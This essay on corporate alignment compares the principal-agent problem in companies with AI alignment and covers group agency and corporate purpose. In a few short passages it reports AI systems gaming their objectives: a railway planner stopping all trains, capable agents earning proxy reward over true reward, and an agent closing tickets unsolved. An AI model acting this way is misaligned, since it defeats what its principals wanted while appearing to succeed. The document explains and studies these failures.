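# Corporate alignment: can companies be aligned with human purposes, and what does the question share with AI alignment?

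## What does it mean to ask whether a company is aligned?

Corporate alignment is how well a company's actions serve the purposes of a stated person or group, such as its shareholders, its customers or the public. The word "alignment" comes from AI research, where it means getting a system to pursue what people want rather than a flawed stand-in for it. Economists and lawyers had studied a similar problem in companies for decades before AI researchers took it up, and in recent years writers in both fields have compared the two.

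### Companies and delegation

A company, or corporation, is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, list four further features that business corporations share across market economies. Limited liability means that the company's creditors can claim its assets but not its owners' personal savings. The owners, called shareholders, can sell their shares without breaking up the business. They hold the votes and receive the profits, usually in proportion to the capital they put in. They elect a board of directors instead of running the company themselves, and the board hires and monitors the senior managers and approves their larger decisions.

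Economists call the one who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard account of what goes wrong between them. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal, and preventing this costs money. Their term "agency costs" covers the sum of three things:

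- what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, including budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules;
- what the agent spends on bonding, that is, on guarantees of good conduct;
- the residual loss, meaning the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones.

The loss can arise when a manager sells shares. A manager who owns the whole company bears the full cost of every dollar spent on a grander office. After selling 40 percent of the shares, the same manager bears only 60 cents and the new shareholders bear the rest, so the grander office becomes more tempting. The shareholders can pay for closer supervision, but past some point it costs more than it saves. For this reason, Jensen and Meckling argued that a company may still be efficient even if it falls short of its greatest possible value. Their paper opens with a much older statement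 of the worry, Adam Smith's 1776 remark that company directors are managers "rather of other people's money than of their own".

A large company involves a chain of these relationships. Lawmakers, acting for the public, provide the legal form. Founders and shareholders use it to set up a business and choose a board, the board appoints managers, and the managers direct employees. At each step, what one group wants can differ from what the next group does.

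Armour and colleagues take the proper goal of company law to be the welfare of everyone whom a firm's activities affect, but the people who set up a company may have a much narrower aim. Limited liability can also work against outsiders. A lender who knows about it can charge a higher interest rate, but a passer-by whom the company negligently injures has had no chance to bargain, and may find little to collect if the company's own assets run out. Within the company, a controlling shareholder can choose directors who favour that shareholder over the others. The board relies on managers to propose and carry out decisions, and so gets much of its information about the business from them. Jensen and Meckling observed that top managers, in turn, need the cooperation of division heads whom they cannot perfectly control, and who can divert some of the company's resources to their own ends.

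Closing one gap does not close the others. Employees may follow instructions exactly while their managers ignore the board, and a board may serve its shareholders faithfully while the business poisons a river.

### The chain behind an AI system

An AI system also has a chain. The public and its lawmakers allow a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build a model. The developer chooses a training objective, a mathematical score that training is designed to increase. Users then give the trained model tasks. Since the developer is usually a company, every gap in the corporate chain may be present before training begins.

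The best-known gap is between what the developer wants and the objective the developer writes down. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the standard case as a poorly or incompletely defined objective, and equates it with the principal-agent problem in economics. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), Columbia Law School's blog on corporations and markets, gives an example in which researchers asked an AI system for a railway network with the lowest risk of collisions, and its solution was to stop all the trains.

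Greater capability can make this worse. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied agents with misspecified rewards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes their results, reporting that the more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward, which was used in training, but a lower true reward, which reflected what the designers wanted.

A second gap can separate the objective from the trained model. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, imagine a developer named Ted who wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and removes race from the training data. The system still reproduces the bias in past hiring, because it picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race.

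A user's instructions to an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision, can also leave much unsettled. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction does not settle which platforms or methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may hand work to other agents. Even instructions for a modest office task can leave room for misinterpretation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent told to resolve customer tickets quickly, which closes them without solving the customers' problems.

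Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into three steps, which apply to a board and its chief executive as well as to a programmer and a model. The principal has to work out which goals would lead to the outcomes she wants, she has to convey those goals to the agent, and the agent has to turn them into the right actions. Misalignment can arise at any step. The principal cannot solve the problem by removing the agent's discretion, because the agent needs it to use the skill or knowledge that made delegation worthwhile. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this as a trade-off within agency costs, in which letting an AI agent take more actions without review lowers monitoring costs but tends to increase the residual loss.

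The two chains differ in where the agent's goals come from. Economists usually take an employee's wishes as given and ask what pay or supervision will make it worthwhile to serve the employer, whereas AI developers try to create the agent's goals. The Blue Sky post therefore calls AI misalignment a new kind of agency problem, one not caused by selfishness, greed or negligence. Korinek and Balwit think the difference is one of degree, in how far the principal can reshape the agent. Managers and military leaders also try to change what their people care about, and programmers often have to work around systems whose basic design they cannot change.

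### Aligned with whom?

Whether a system is aligned depends on whose purposes count. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two standards. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two standards differ in whether they count externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

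Their AI example is a recommendation system that a man named Mark builds to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but it also increases political polarisation. If Mark learns of this and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. If he is dismayed, the same system with the same effects is also a direct failure, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

The American drug maker Purdue Pharma is a fair corporate parallel. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, recalls that Purdue marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors. To the extent that the owners wanted sales, the company served them, at least until the legal consequences arrived, but it was badly misaligned with patients.

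A company can be socially aligned even if some people lose from what it does. When one company improves its product and takes customers from a rival, the rival suffers, but most societies accept such losses as part of lawful competition. Social alignment also does not require people to agree about everything. Majority votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining individual preferences avoids this kind of problem in general, short of letting one person dictate. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ordering, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about B and C. A system is then socially misaligned if it picks B or C when A was available, but the ordering does not rank B against C. On many questions, society therefore does not yet have a goal for companies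 or AI to follow.

Society has mostly relied on the two standards together, with laws and customs binding the operator and the operator controlling the machine. This works only if the operator obeys the norms and the machine obeys the operator. A company bent on profit can violate the norms even when its machines obey it. In experiments with language models, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that a single sentence naming profitability as the primary objective made the models more permissive in borderline safety cases, though the sentence contained no instruction to discount risk.

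In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, Weitzel (2024) writes that corporate theorists discuss what AI researchers call alignment with the user as agency costs, and alignment with society as corporate purpose. He argues that these have been the central concern of corporate theory for a century, and that AI researchers could borrow from the results, with adaptations.

The translation is useful but rough. Agency costs include spending on supervision, so a company can serve its shareholders closely and still have high agency costs, whereas alignment normally refers only to the match between actions and wishes. Corporate purpose is a debate about whom a company should serve, and "the shareholders alone" is one possible answer. Social alignment assumes that everyone affected counts. Jensen and Meckling would have objected to the vocabulary altogether, since they regarded the firm as a legal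 fiction with no motives of its own. Korinek and Balwit treat an organisation as an agent wherever describing it by its goals is useful, and that is enough for asking whether its actions serve someone's purposes.

### Where the comparison came from

The idea that a company should answer to a stated purpose is as old as the corporate charter. *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design* (Langlois, 2026) traces the corporate form to medieval towns, guilds, universities and monasteries, many of which sought charters as protection against kings and lords. The business corporation developed mainly out of the long-distance trading companies of the early modern period, especially the Dutch and English East India Companies, which combined transferable shares and central management with state monopolies. In 1720 the British Parliament barred associations from acting as corporations without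 authority from the Crown or Parliament. It repealed that law in 1825, passed a general incorporation act in 1844 and added limited liability in 1855 and 1856. From then on founders could form a company by registering it, without persuading the state that their venture deserved a charter.

The historical record does not support the claim, made by some critics of modern business, that companies began as instruments of the common good and profit later took over. Langlois notes that most nineteenth-century American corporations were never chartered for "public purposes." The British state did use chartered companies for a public end, but that end was empire, and companies carried out almost all of the country's early colonial exploration and exploitation. After the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the East India Company, owned by investors in London, ruled territory in India. Such companies may have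 been reasonably well aligned with their shareholders and the Crown, but they were never aligned with the people they ruled or with humanity at large.

The modern argument about corporate purpose took shape in an exchange between two American law professors in 1931 and 1932. Adolf Berle held that directors exercise their powers in trust for the shareholders. Merrick Dodd replied that business has a social function as well as a profit-making one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law, cites their exchange as the start of a long dispute over companies and the harm they do to outsiders. In present-day terms, Berle was mainly concerned with direct alignment, and Dodd wanted something closer to social alignment.

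AI entered the discussion much later. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross described corporations as "slow AIs", a phrase O'Reilly used in 2023 to argue that people had already built machines with one overriding command, to increase profit. Kolt singles out a 2019 paper in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the objective of an AI system to an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not cover every circumstance. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, used the episode to ask what corporate lawyers could learn about their old problems from AI safety, and what people working on AI safety could learn from corporate law.

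## Can a company have goals of its own?

Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" describes the company itself or is shorthand for what its managers, directors and shareholders intend. If it is shorthand, aligning a company means aligning the people who run it. If the company has goals of its own, those goals may survive a change of managers, and good intentions among the staff may not be enough to align it.

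The British philosopher Anthony Quinton defended the shorthand view in 1975. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) reports his claim that crediting a group with a belief or an emotion is an indirect way of crediting its members with it. In Quinton's example, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it.

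A company has an official way of making decisions, which a group such as the working class lacks. In 1984, the American philosopher Peter French called this the corporate internal decision structure. It consists of a chart of posts and responsibilities, plus rules that determine which decisions count as the company's. French argued that when managers follow those rules to approve a merger, the merger is the company's own act, and the company's reasons for it may differ from the managers' personal ones.

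### What it takes to be an agent

French's structure explains how a company can act, but a company with goals also needs something that works like belief and desire. Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the conditions in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates them. An intentional agent has:

- representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are;
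- motivational states, which encode its goals, or how it would like things to be;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

In a company, accounts and sales forecasts could fill the first role and adopted plans the second, while the employees do the acting. These conditions are easy to meet. List accepts that even a thermostat can meet them, since it registers the actual temperature, has a target temperature and switches the heating to bring the room to that target. A company can therefore meet them without being conscious or feeling anything.

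List argues from two premises that companies really are agents and don't merely resemble them. The first is that social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of some organised groups without treating them as intentional agents. The second is that if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has that property. It follows that we are provisionally justified in believing that these groups are agents.

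To support the first premise, List points to economists, who model firms as rational maximisers of profit, and to scholars of international relations, who modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being does. The premise does not cover every group. Nobody explains how pedestrians move along a street by attributing a goal to the crowd, and when workers go on strike, the agents are the individual workers, even though they act together. A company whose members fight over its direction still counts as an agent if outsiders need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

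The second premise applies a general rule about science, that the best guide to what exists is what the best theories require. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on this basis. The justification is provisional, because a better theory may not need the property.

Most of the dispute concerns the first premise, because a description can be useful without being indispensable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a less demanding test. He called something an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the "intentional stance", which means treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting its behaviour from them. A dog passes this test, but a volcano doesn't, because geologists can predict its behaviour better from physical causes. List regards successful prediction as good evidence of agency but not as agency itself, because a system could behave as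 if it had a goal and still lack the inner states that make something an agent. On Dennett's view, there would be nothing more to find out about whether the system had the goal.

### Three directors and a product launch

The best-known argument that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable, and each has a consistent opinion.

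| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think the product is safe, and two think it is profitable. Under the agreed rule, these majority views mean the company should launch it, but two directors oppose the launch. The board cannot adopt the majority view on all three questions without contradicting itself, so the outcome depends on how it votes, even though the directors' opinions stay the same. Under what philosophers call the premise-based procedure, the directors vote on safety and on profitability and then apply the rule, so the company launches the product. If they vote only on the launch, it does not.

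Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In List's version, a defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of three judges rejects a different condition, so all three think he is not liable. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so a court that votes on the conditions separately will find him liable. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, generalised the puzzle and called it the "discursive dilemma". He argued that it will arise for any group that avows purposes, and that such a group has to resolve it by making itself consistent as a group, because having consistent members is not enough.

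Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a group complete and consistent judgments while meeting three modest conditions: it must accept any consistent opinions the members may hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question only by the members' answers to that question, in the same way for every question. The premise-based procedure violates the last condition, because the board never counts votes on the launch itself.

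The proof shows that a company's verdict on a question need not be shared by most of its members, or even by any of them. But the verdict still depends on them. Once the board has adopted the premise-based procedure, the directors' votes on safety and profitability fully determine whether it launches. List and Pettit accept this, saying that a group's attitudes "supervene" on its members' contributions, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot change unless those contributions do.

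The launch is also a better example of a company having its own judgment than its own goal. All three directors want to launch if and only if the product is safe and profitable, and the company has that aim because they do.

But goals can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a company with three directors can afford only two of three policies: higher wages, lower prices and a bigger dividend. If each director favours a different pair, every policy has two votes out of three. A board that followed the majority on each policy would promise all three and have to break a promise. For workers and lenders to be able to rely on the company, it must sometimes keep to an earlier decision even though most directors would now vote the other way. This is probably the clearest sense in which a company can have goals "over and above" those of its members. The members still supply the votes and the procedure,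 but the commitment binds them even when most of them no longer want it.

Real boards normally vote on the proposal itself. Companies come closer to the premise-based procedure when they divide the work, so that one department certifies safety, another forecasts profit, and the company sells any product that passes both. The company may then act on an overall judgment that no one in it made.

### The case that only people have goals

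Jensen and Meckling rejected the idea that a company has goals of its own. They regarded the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or connecting point, for contracts among managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. All these people have their own aims, and the firm's behavior is the outcome of their dealings, much as the price of wheat is the outcome of many trades. When wheat becomes more expensive after a poor harvest, economists do not conclude that the market wants to save grain.

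This objection challenges List's first premise. He cites the economic theory of the firm as evidence that social scientists need the concept of corporate agency, but Jensen and Meckling designed one of the most influential theories of the firm to do without it. They did not, however, show that every useful explanation can do without it. A company has a board, a budget and a procedure for deciding what it will do next year, all of which a wheat market lacks. The contracts also leave many decisions open, and somebody has to make those decisions by a procedure that the parties recognise as the company's. A company's ability to sign contracts in its own name is weaker evidence of agency, because a shell company with no staff can do that too.

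Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, disputes the voting argument. He starts from a principle of parsimony that List and Pettit also accept: we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. He grants that majorities can be inconsistent, but denies that the group therefore controls its own judgments, because individuals can steer the result.

One way to stop the launch is to control the agenda. If director B prepares the board's agenda, B can put only the launch to a vote, and it will fail by two to one. The other way is to vote strategically, which works even under the premise-based procedure. B can vote that the product is unsafe, contrary to B's real opinion, and the launch will fail because only A will have voted that it is safe. Moen relies on a well-known theorem that when there are three or more possible outcomes, members can manipulate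 any procedure except a dictatorship. He reasons that if the product goes on sale, it is because B and C cared more about expressing their views on safety and profitability than about the final decision.

Moen also describes a case where treating the group as an agent is misleading. In a version with the board's three directors, all of them know the product is safe, but B and C expect it to lose money. B and C are unsure how the others will vote, so they also declare the product unsafe to make sure it is rejected. The company has now officially judged the product unsafe, even though the evidence is clear and every director believes it is safe. The directors' motives explain this judgment, which would baffle anyone who treated the company as a single mind.

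List and Pettit reply by comparing a company to a brain. They argue that an observer who looks only at individual members will miss patterns in what the group does, just as nobody can understand a person by following individual neurons. Moen answers that directors, unlike neurons, scheme. List had already considered a similar objection. He argues that if a surgeon replaced part of someone's brain with a device that was itself an agent, the person's actions would still belong to the person and not to the device. That is a good reply on the question of whose action it is, but it does not answer Moen's point about explanation, since anyone trying to predict what the patient would do would want to know the device's goals.

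Moen's own account is more convincing for three directors who know one another's minds than for a company of fifty thousand people. He infers what B and C cared about from how the vote went, so he can take either a launch or a rejection as confirmation that individuals were in control. But a director may vote sincerely out of duty, or because she cannot guess what the others will do, and then the procedure affects the outcome in a way nobody intended. In a separate paper, Moen challenges even the weaker claim that treating groups as agents helps people predict and explain what the groups do.

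The dispute is still active. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues against List and Pettit by drawing on the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation to an evolved ability to form joint goals. On the account she draws from him, a group is only a set of individuals who have synchronised their intentions. She argues that List and Pettit introduce a group mind only because the voting results would otherwise prevent the group from being an agent, when they could conclude that the members had failed to form one. She also argues that the convenience of talking about group agents doesn't show that they exist. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, are simpler than a description of every particle in a gas, yet they reduce to the statistics of the particles.

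The comparison with gases does not clearly favour her side. Physicists can derive the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules, and they still treat temperature as real. A company's goals might likewise be real even if they consist only of facts about people, their procedures and their records. For alignment, much of the disagreement is then about emphasis. Moen treats decision procedures as part of the environment to which members respond, and List and Pettit agree that a company can do nothing unless its members act. On either view, anyone who wants to change a company's behaviour has to look at both the procedures and the motives of the people who use them.

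### Goals without responsibility

An agent can have goals without being answerable for what it does. A cat hunting a bird has beliefs and desires, but nobody thinks it is morally guilty. List therefore separates intentional agents, which act on beliefs and goals, from moral agents, which can also judge whether their choices are right or wrong and respond to that judgment. He argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it is a moral agent, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and has control over its choice.

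Pettit thinks a well-organised company can meet all three conditions. Its compliance department or ethics committee can judge a plan impermissible, and its managers can then drop the plan. He calls such a company "conversable", meaning that outsiders can put moral reasons to it and ask it for a justification. Whether a company is conversable depends on how it is set up. If its ethics committee never changes a decision, the company would hardly be a moral agent, though it would still be an intentional one.

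Pettit's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, yet the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Voting can produce a similar shortfall in responsibility. If a board of nine approves a reckless plan by seven votes to two, no single director could have stopped it by voting differently.

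A company is not guilty of a harm just because few people can be blamed for it. List concedes this, noting that hardly anyone may be to blame for the enormous damage a hurricane does, yet no one holds the hurricane responsible. He proposes that regulators let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. Under that rule, a ferry company without such structures should never have been allowed to run ferries.

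Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, deny that groups can bear moral responsibility, even if a group's attitudes differ from its members'. The members create the group to serve a purpose of their own, which becomes the core of the group's values. They also choose its decision procedure, which is its only means of critical reflection. Attitudes that depart from the members' are part of the design, just as a machine's builders may want it to give answers they didn't expect. A group also acts only through members who remain in control of their own parts. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that a group depends too much on its members to be fairly blamed in its own right.

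The argument fits a small partnership better than an old public company. Most employees of such a company had no say in its purpose or procedures, and the people who did may be long dead. That weakens the claim that the present members are in control, though it does not show that the company itself is in control.

Hakli and Mäkelä do not think that the same argument fully covers robots, which can act without continuous human control. They turn instead to the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that autonomy depends on how someone came by her values. On his view, if two people have identical minds, but one developed her values herself and manipulators implanted the other's, only the first is autonomous. Engineers give a robot its capacities, so it might not be responsible even if it has every capacity that moral agency seems to require. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*,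 Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) also deny that teams of humans and machines are morally responsible.

List compares the designer of an AI system to a parent, who strongly shapes who a child becomes but is not normally responsible for what the child does as an adult. Hakli and Mäkelä could fairly respond that parents do not choose a child's values the way an engineer can choose a machine's objective. This dispute over responsibility does not settle whether companies have goals, because both sides can accept that companies and robots are intentional agents.

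### A company as a kind of artificial intelligence

List goes further and suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. His reasoning depends on functionalism, the view that something is a mind or an agent because of how its states work together, not what it is made of. If this is right, agency can run on biological hardware, as in humans and other animals, on electronic hardware, as in robots, or on social hardware, as in companies, where people and their procedures do the processing. He borrows the idea of "social software" from the logician Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other institutions that can be understood as computations carried out by people. A company combines information from many sources, updates its plans and acts, and it is artificial in the sense that people designed it.

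The classification helps most with questions about structure, such as how a system combines conflicting inputs or whether its decisions are consistent. It does not imply that companies and AI models have similar goals or abilities. List points out a large difference. People make up a company, so its attitudes always depend on theirs, while the people who build an AI system are not part of it and can leave it running. An employee who finds an order repugnant can refuse it, which may leave the company unable to act, but the parts of an AI model cannot refuse. The distinction becomes less clear as companies hand more of their work to AI systems, since their social hardware is then partly electronic.

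### Finding out what a company's goal is

If a company can have a goal, an outsider needs some way to tell what it is. The charter, which founders file to create the company, is usually uninformative. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, founders may simply write that the company's purpose is to engage in any lawful activity.

A mission statement is more specific and easy to write. It becomes evidence of a company's goals when managers use it to turn down something profitable, or when staff and customers can cite it against a decision and get an answer. An outsider can learn more from pay and promotion, because they affect what thousands of employees do day to day. If a bank promotes the branch managers who open the most accounts, its employees will probably open accounts, even if the bank says it values service. But incentives show what the company's leaders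 chose to measure, which may differ from what they wanted.

A company's conduct is the best evidence of its goals when its possible goals conflict. A drug company that sells an effective medicine is both healing patients and earning money, so the sales don't show which of the two it would give up. Its response to a proposed warning label that would protect patients but reduce sales is more informative. Purdue Pharma's lobbying to limit the warnings about OxyContin is better evidence of its priorities than any statement it made about patients.

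Even then, an observer has to work out beliefs and goals together. A company that sells a dangerous product may care little about safety, or it may wrongly believe that the product is safe. The company behind the ferry disaster may have been sloppy because it put something else ahead of its passengers' lives, or because news of danger did not reach anyone who could act on it. Investigators can tell these explanations apart by tracing who knew what and when. They cannot rely on the minutes alone, since directors may have voted strategically, as in Moen's case of the safe product recorded as unsafe.

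A change of leadership can also help show whether a goal belongs to the company. If a new chief executive has different values but the company keeps making the same choice, and gives up as much to make it, the goal probably lies more in its procedures, contracts and incentives than in any one person. An individualist can answer that the company hires and promotes people who want the same things, which can be checked only by looking at how it recruits. If the company's choices reverse with every new executive, or differ between divisions, it may have no stable goal of its own on that matter, and it makes more sense to ask what the people in charge want.

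## Whose purposes should a company serve?

Even if we know which goal a company pursues, we can still ask which goal it should pursue. Lawyers and economists call this the question of corporate purpose. In alignment terms, they disagree about the target, namely whose interests managers should serve and whether those interests include anything besides money.

### Profit within the rules

*A Friedman doctrine*, by the American economist Milton Friedman (1970), gave the answer that most later writers have defended or attacked. Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and has to run the business as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". If people set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, its manager should aim to provide that service rather than profit. Someone who owns a business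 outright may spend its money on any cause. Friedman's basic principle is therefore loyalty to the owners, and the profit goal follows from an assumption about what most owners want.

Friedman's main argument compares corporate good works to taxation. Suppose an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's own interest justifies. He is spending the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages fall. In effect he is imposing a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds, though no voter chose him to do either. He may also use the proceeds badly, since skill in making and selling a product does not qualify anyone to fight inflation or poverty. Some people replied that such problems were too urgent to leave to legislators. Friedman answered that these people had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow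 citizens and were trying to get their way undemocratically.

Friedman's best-known formula is that a business should increase its profits through open competition "without deception or fraud". By that test, Purdue Pharma was wrong to market OxyContin as non-addictive, however much it earned. Friedman also said that companies should respect ethical custom. This limit is harder to apply, because he did not explain which customs count, or what a manager should do when custom condemns something that the law allows. A broad reading of ethical custom would include much of the social responsibility he was attacking.

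A more serious difficulty is that companies help shape the rules. Friedman relied on voters and legislators to deal with pollution and similar harms, but Purdue lobbied regulators to limit the warnings on its own drug. His argument is strongest when governments make companies pay for the damage they do. A company that owes full compensation for its pollution can maximise profit without leaving anyone worse off, because the cost of the damage is already deducted from its profit.

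### Shareholders who care about more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that managers should serve shareholders, but argue that shareholders care about more than money. Many people pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car because they care about the harm the cheaper choice does. If they consider that harm as consumers, they may well want the companies they own to consider it too. Hart and Zingales therefore distinguish shareholder value, the market price of the shares, from shareholder welfare, which includes everything shareholders care about.

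Suppose polluting a river would add $1 million to a company's profit and do $3 million of harm to people downstream. The shareholders give that harm half the weight they give their own money.

| Choice | Profit | Harm to others | Worth to the shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollute | $1m | $3m | −$0.5m |
| Do not pollute | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pollute, then pay $0.4m to undo the harm | $0.6m | $0 | $0.6m |

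If only the first two choices exist, the shareholders gain $1 million from polluting but count the harm as $1.5 million, so they would rather forgo the profit, even though it would raise the share price. In general, shareholders will give up a profit if the weight they put on the harm is greater than the profit divided by the harm, which is one-third here.

The third choice changes the answer if anyone can undo the harm for $0.4 million. The company should then take the profit, and the shareholders can pay for the clean-up out of their dividends, which leaves them with $0.6 million and a clean river. Friedman is right in this case and about most corporate charity, since shareholders can give to a charity themselves at least as well as a company can for them.

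The dispute therefore depends on whether the harm can be separated from the profit. Hart and Zingales think it often cannot. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who dislike this could donate their dividends to gun control campaigns, but that may achieve much less than if Walmart did not sell the magazines. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont had to choose between releasing the toxic substance PFOA into the Ohio River and investing in incineration. It did not incinerate, and individual shareholders had no practical way to reverse the result.

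Even a harm that money can undo may remain if each shareholder waits for the others to pay. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) point out that a company can overcome this problem because every shareholder bears part of its costs. For pure charity, they suggest that a founder could get the same benefit by setting up a separate foundation.

How much shareholders would give up depends on how responsible they feel, and Hart and Zingales made different assumptions about this in their two papers. In 2017 they assumed that a shareholder takes responsibility for the harm in proportion to her stake. In 2022 they assumed that she considers the whole effect on other people. They imagined that the retailer Costco could stop giving antibiotics to chickens at a cost of 120, which would reduce drug resistance and spare the public harm worth 180. A shareholder who owns a third of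 the company would lose 40. Everyone else would gain 100 on balance, because the public would gain 180 and the other shareholders would lose 80. She votes to stop if she gives other people's welfare more than two-fifths of the weight she gives her own.

A shareholder with 1 percent would lose only 1.2, so a weight of about 2 percent is enough to change her vote. Under the 2017 assumption, both shareholders would need a weight above two-thirds. The hopeful conclusion that small shareholders will vote for the public good therefore depends heavily on the later assumption. Hart and Zingales deliberately avoided that assumption in 2017 so that concern for others would not overwhelm a small investor's interest in profit.

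Recent votes give their view some support. In 2021, 81 percent of DuPont's shareholders backed a proposal that the company disclose how much plastic it releases, and 64 percent of ExxonMobil's asked it to report whether its lobbying fitted the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The votes show that many investors, or the funds voting for them, care about these subjects, but because disclosure costs little, they don't show how much profit investors would sacrifice.

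Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers could pass off their own preferences as ethics, and they propose that managers poll the shareholders on major questions. Friedman had already objected that activists who win a shareholder vote force other shareholders to contribute to a cause against their will. Hart and Zingales reply that no choice is neutral. If DuPont reduces its plastic waste, shareholders who want only profit lose money, and if it doesn't, shareholders who care about the waste suffer a loss they did not agree to either.

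That is a good answer to the charge of taxation, but it does not make shareholders a substitute for the electorate. Votes go with shares, so the rich have more of them, and the people downstream may have none. The method can also serve any political cause. Hart and Zingales note that opponents of abortion who held shares in the American distributor of an abortion pill might want it to scale back sales. Shareholder welfare is a richer form of direct alignment, but outsiders still count only as far as the shareholders care about them.

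### When a higher share price hurts the shareholder

Shareholder value can be a poor guide even for shareholders who care only about themselves. A company may raise its share price by polluting the air its owners breathe, or by trapping customers in a contract when some are also its owners. It may also damage its owners' other investments. Suppose an investor holds 1 percent of each of two rivals, and one gains $10 million in value by destroying $30 million of the other's. She gains $100,000 on the first holding but loses $300,000 on the second.

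Many investors are in this position because they spread their money over many companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the rise of such portfolios a fundamental change in capital markets. An investor with such a portfolio has a financial reason to care about the harm one company does to others, including the cost of drug-resistant infections.

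This investor's interests may conflict with the public's. Hart and Zingales warn that people who own all the firms in an industry may prefer them to compete less. They cite a study by José Azar and colleagues, which found that shared ownership raised American airline fares by 3 to 7 percent. Other economists have since attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares, and the size of the effect is still disputed. If the effect is real, managers who served their diversified shareholders more faithfully would leave passengers worse off.

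### Duties to everyone

Stakeholder theory widens the group whose interests count. The management scholar R. Edward Freeman set out its most influential version in 1984. He argued that managers must take account of everyone who can affect, or is affected by, the company's pursuit of its purpose. That includes workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours as well as shareholders.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, separate two ideas that are often called stakeholder governance. On the instrumental view, a company should treat its stakeholders well because this pays in the long run. Friedman accepted this. He thought a large employer might sensibly spend money on its town to attract good workers, and objected only to calling this social responsibility. The pluralistic view changes the company's goal. It holds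 that the welfare of stakeholders matters in itself, so managers may sometimes help them at the shareholders' expense.

One economic argument for giving managers a duty to consider employees' interests is that contracts are incomplete. An employee may spend years learning to run machinery that no other firm uses, and no contract can protect her against every decision that later managers might make. If she expects them to sacrifice her interests whenever it becomes profitable, she has less reason to learn the skill, and the company loses too. Managers who have a duty to consider her interests may therefore create more value in total.

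Defenders of shareholder control apply similar reasoning to investors. Workers can quit, and lenders have contracts that fix what the company owes them. Shareholders receive only what is left, and if managers are wasting it, shareholders can leave only by selling at a price that already reflects the waste. The most exposed group differs between businesses, which helps explain why some founders set up cooperatives that give the votes to workers, producers or customers.

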